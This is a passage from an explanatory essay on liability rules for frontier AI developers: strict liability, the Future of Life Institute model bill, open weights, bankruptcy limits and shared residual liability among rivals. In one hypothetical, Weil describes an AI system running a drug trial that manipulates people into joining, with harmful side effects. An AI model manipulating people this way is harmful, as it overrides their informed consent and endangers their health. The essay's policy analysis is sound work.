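Legislatures can change the rule without waiting for such a case. Henson (2024) argued in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits a technology whose creators admit they do not know what it can do. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea was gaining support by October 2026. Grande (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that senators from both parties wanted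 civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, declares that developing, training or releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous. A court would therefore not have to apply the two conditions. The bill's findings state that the rule applies "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice", so following a shared standard would not be a defence.

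Strict liability would apply only if a model caused at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths, injuries and property damage can come from one event or accumulate over twelve months. Illinois's SB 3444 used similar thresholds to shield developers instead.

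Although only two patients died, the hospital attack might qualify if a court decided that locking a hospital group's records had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Chatbot deaths could also qualify if one developer's models caused a hundred of them within a year. A family suing over the fortieth death would not yet know whether it had to prove carelessness, because that would depend on how many more people died before the year ended.

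The bill applies only to frontier developers. It exempts independent companies that only use, host or resell the model, along with ordinary users and universities. It also cancels contracts that would make a customer cover the developer's liability. Tsalidis complains that frontier companies use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test the model.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model that caused harm, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose one developer trains a model, a second trains it further, and the result causes $2 billion of damage. A court attributes 70% of the damage to the first developer. If the victims collect everything from the second, it can claim $1.4 billion back from the first. But if the first is bankrupt, the second bears the whole loss. Each developer therefore has a reason to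 examine the other's safety work before they share a model.

### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Weil thinks that strict liability would slow AI development only when it should. If a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay enough to cover the developer's expected liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that many of the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. In one of his examples, a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, but earns nothing extra when an answer prevents a poisoning, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil would use subsidies to reward activities that benefit the public, but a general grant would not change the developer's reasons for making the model refuse these questions.

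A law limited to catastrophes mostly avoids this problem, because questions about medicine rarely lead to one. The problem remains for skills such as finding flaws in software, which help both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line between a model that attacks infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds them in simple code. Under the model bill, courts would have to draw fewer such lines, because liability depends mainly on the harm that occurred. But a developer would still pay for the attacks its model enabled and get nothing for those it helped to prevent.

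Developers that publish their weights would bear the heaviest burden. Under the bill, they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use or modification of a model for five years after its release, although they could not monitor or withdraw it. If a start-up removed the safeguards and a criminal used the modified model, victims could sue only the original developer under the bill, though they could still sue the start-up for negligence.

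Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. For a model that could cause a catastrophe once someone removed its safeguards, this would be the purpose of the bill. But Ramakrishnan argues that publishing weights also lets outsiders study a model and reduces the power of a few large companies. If equally dangerous models were already widespread, releasing one more might help defenders more than attackers. A jury could weigh these benefits in a negligence case, but they would be irrelevant under strict liability.

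### Proving what caused the harm

Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. Weil considers that requirement a serious obstacle in negligence cases, because models are so opaque that it is hard to prove more testing would have prevented a particular failure.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the requirement, as they have in other fields. He cites a 1962 case about a sailor who fell overboard. The crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after they last saw him, and the captain chose not to search. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court made the defendant pay full damages. In the hospital case, strong evidence that the developer had been careless might make up for weak evidence that more testing would have stopped the attack. But plaintiffs cannot count on this,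 and it helps them only after they have shown carelessness.

Neither rule helps victims who cannot find out which model an attacker used. A hosted service can keep logs, but a criminal can run published weights on his own computer and then delete them. This gives developers a perverse reason to publish a dangerous model, because victims will struggle to trace the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, since a jury may find the riskier form of release careless. Strict liability would not penalise that choice.

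### Disasters too expensive to pay for

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a developer poor incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. He imagines a company with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other.

The table adds invented figures for the company's profits and assumes that it has $500 billion to lose. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

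| | Careful release | Quick release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if nothing goes wrong | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected harm to others | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected payment under strict liability | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Company's expected gain under strict liability | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Company's expected gain under negligence, if only the quick release is careless | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Under strict liability the company would lose $500 billion in either disaster, so it chooses the quick release, which brings a larger profit but is the worst option for everyone else. Under negligence it chooses the careful release, because taking care frees it from liability.

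A company that could pay for either disaster would release nothing under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $7 billion on the careful release and $44 billion on the quick one. Under negligence it would make the careful release and expect to gain $3 billion, although the expected harm to others is $10 billion. Weil's objection applies to this kind of release. But if the release also gave the public $9 billion of benefits that the company could not charge for, it would be worth making, and strict liability would still prevent it.

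The table also shows a tension between two of Ramakrishnan's replies to Weil. A company escapes liability for the careful release only if juries do not find the decision to release negligent in itself. If they always did, the company with $500 billion would expect to lose as much as under strict liability and would choose the quick release again. It would stay with the careful release only if it thought the chance of such a finding was below 40%. Negligence law can therefore let juries question the release itself or reward a poorer company for precautions, but it is hard to do both fully.

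Weil accepts that bankruptcy limits the effect of strict liability, and would add punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The defendant would pay for those injuries and for the risk, revealed by the system's behaviour, of a much larger disaster.

This would work only if near misses were much more common than disasters. Weil calculates that punitive damages could deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that had not happened, and he admits that researchers still need to develop methods for this.

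### Making rivals share the cost

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He borrows the idea from the state associations that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

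The developers would then have a strong financial reason to watch one another. In the example above, the rivals would expect to pay $5 billion if the company chose the careful release and $45 billion if it chose the quick one, assuming they could afford it. Persuading the company to choose the careful release would save them $40 billion and cost the company only $3 billion in profit. Friedman suggests that they might agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits or give each other tools for controlling models. They could also set up a joint insurance scheme with better cover for members that took more precautions, as many large American law firms have done for professional liability.

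One objection is that a company might take less care if its rivals would pay for its mistakes. Friedman would reduce this danger by making the company that caused the harm use up its own money first. He also points out that the public already bears the costs a bankrupt company leaves behind. Shifting those costs to rivals would place them on companies better able to reduce the risk.

The formula for sharing the cost seems a weaker part of the proposal. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a large developer that tested thoroughly could owe more than a small, careless one. Rivals also have limited power over a company that refuses to show them its tests. An agreement to exclude it from the market could break competition law, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption only for genuine cooperation on safety. Sharing the cost would work better if the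 law also gave an independent body access to each developer's safety records.

Friedman's scheme is compatible with both negligence and strict liability, because it determines only who pays after a court has found a developer liable. But if courts rarely found developers liable, rivals would face little risk of having to pay and so would have little reason to watch one another.

### Using different rules for different harms

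A care standard could apply to ordinary harm and strict liability to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's bill would allow this, since it leaves existing negligence claims in place. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would let people bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

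*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure, but Weil opposes such caps because he thinks they help compensate victims without preventing catastrophes.

Legislators could also divide cases in other ways:

- **By certification.** *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes proposals to protect certified companies from most lawsuits and impose strict liability for harm from uncertified AI. A shared standard would become very valuable to developers under such a law, and a lax one would be very dangerous to the public.
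- **By the available evidence.** *Acting with AI* (2026) would have courts look for fault when they can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned what they did, and sees strict liability as better for compensating victims when that evidence is missing.
- **By victim.** A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care, as Landes, in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, reports. The hospital patients would not benefit, because they never used the model.

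Dividing cases by the size of the harm seems sensible but has two problems. A developer makes one decision about a release without knowing how large any resulting harm will be, and the division applies strict liability to the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. The division should work best for harm above the bill's thresholds that a large company could still pay for, perhaps from a few billion dollars to a hundred billion. For anything larger, a legislature would need to add something like Friedman's scheme or checks before release. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that liability of any kind is inadequate for such risks.

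Courts might also start to consider whether a developer took reasonable care, even under a strict liability rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how strict product liability moved towards negligence in cases about designs and warnings, where plaintiffs now have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that a warning was inadequate. A statute would need clear wording to prevent the same shift.

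### Whether companies would still want a standard

Strict liability would remove one of the main reasons to agree on a standard, since a developer could not use compliance as a defence. Ramakrishnan worries that it could also weaken lawyers' influence inside companies. Under negligence law, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that following best practices will help protect them from ruin. Strict liability would take away that argument, and people who are less cautious by profession may make more of the decisions.

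Companies would still have other uses for a standard. Engineers would need to know which precautions reduce harm most cheaply, because their employer would pay for any remaining harm. Insurers would want conditions they could check before selling a policy. A developer might also use compliance to show that it had not been reckless and should not pay punitive damages. If strict liability covered only catastrophes, the standard would still count as evidence in ordinary negligence cases.

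A standard written for these purposes might be stricter. Companies that expect compliance to protect them in court have a reason to choose tests they can easily pass, but an easy test doesn't help a company that has to pay for the harm anyway. This holds only for harm the company can afford to pay for. Developers might also keep their best precautions to themselves, since a rival's accident would not cost them anything directly. Under Friedman's scheme, a rival's accident would cost them directly, so they would have more reason to write those precautions into a shared standard.
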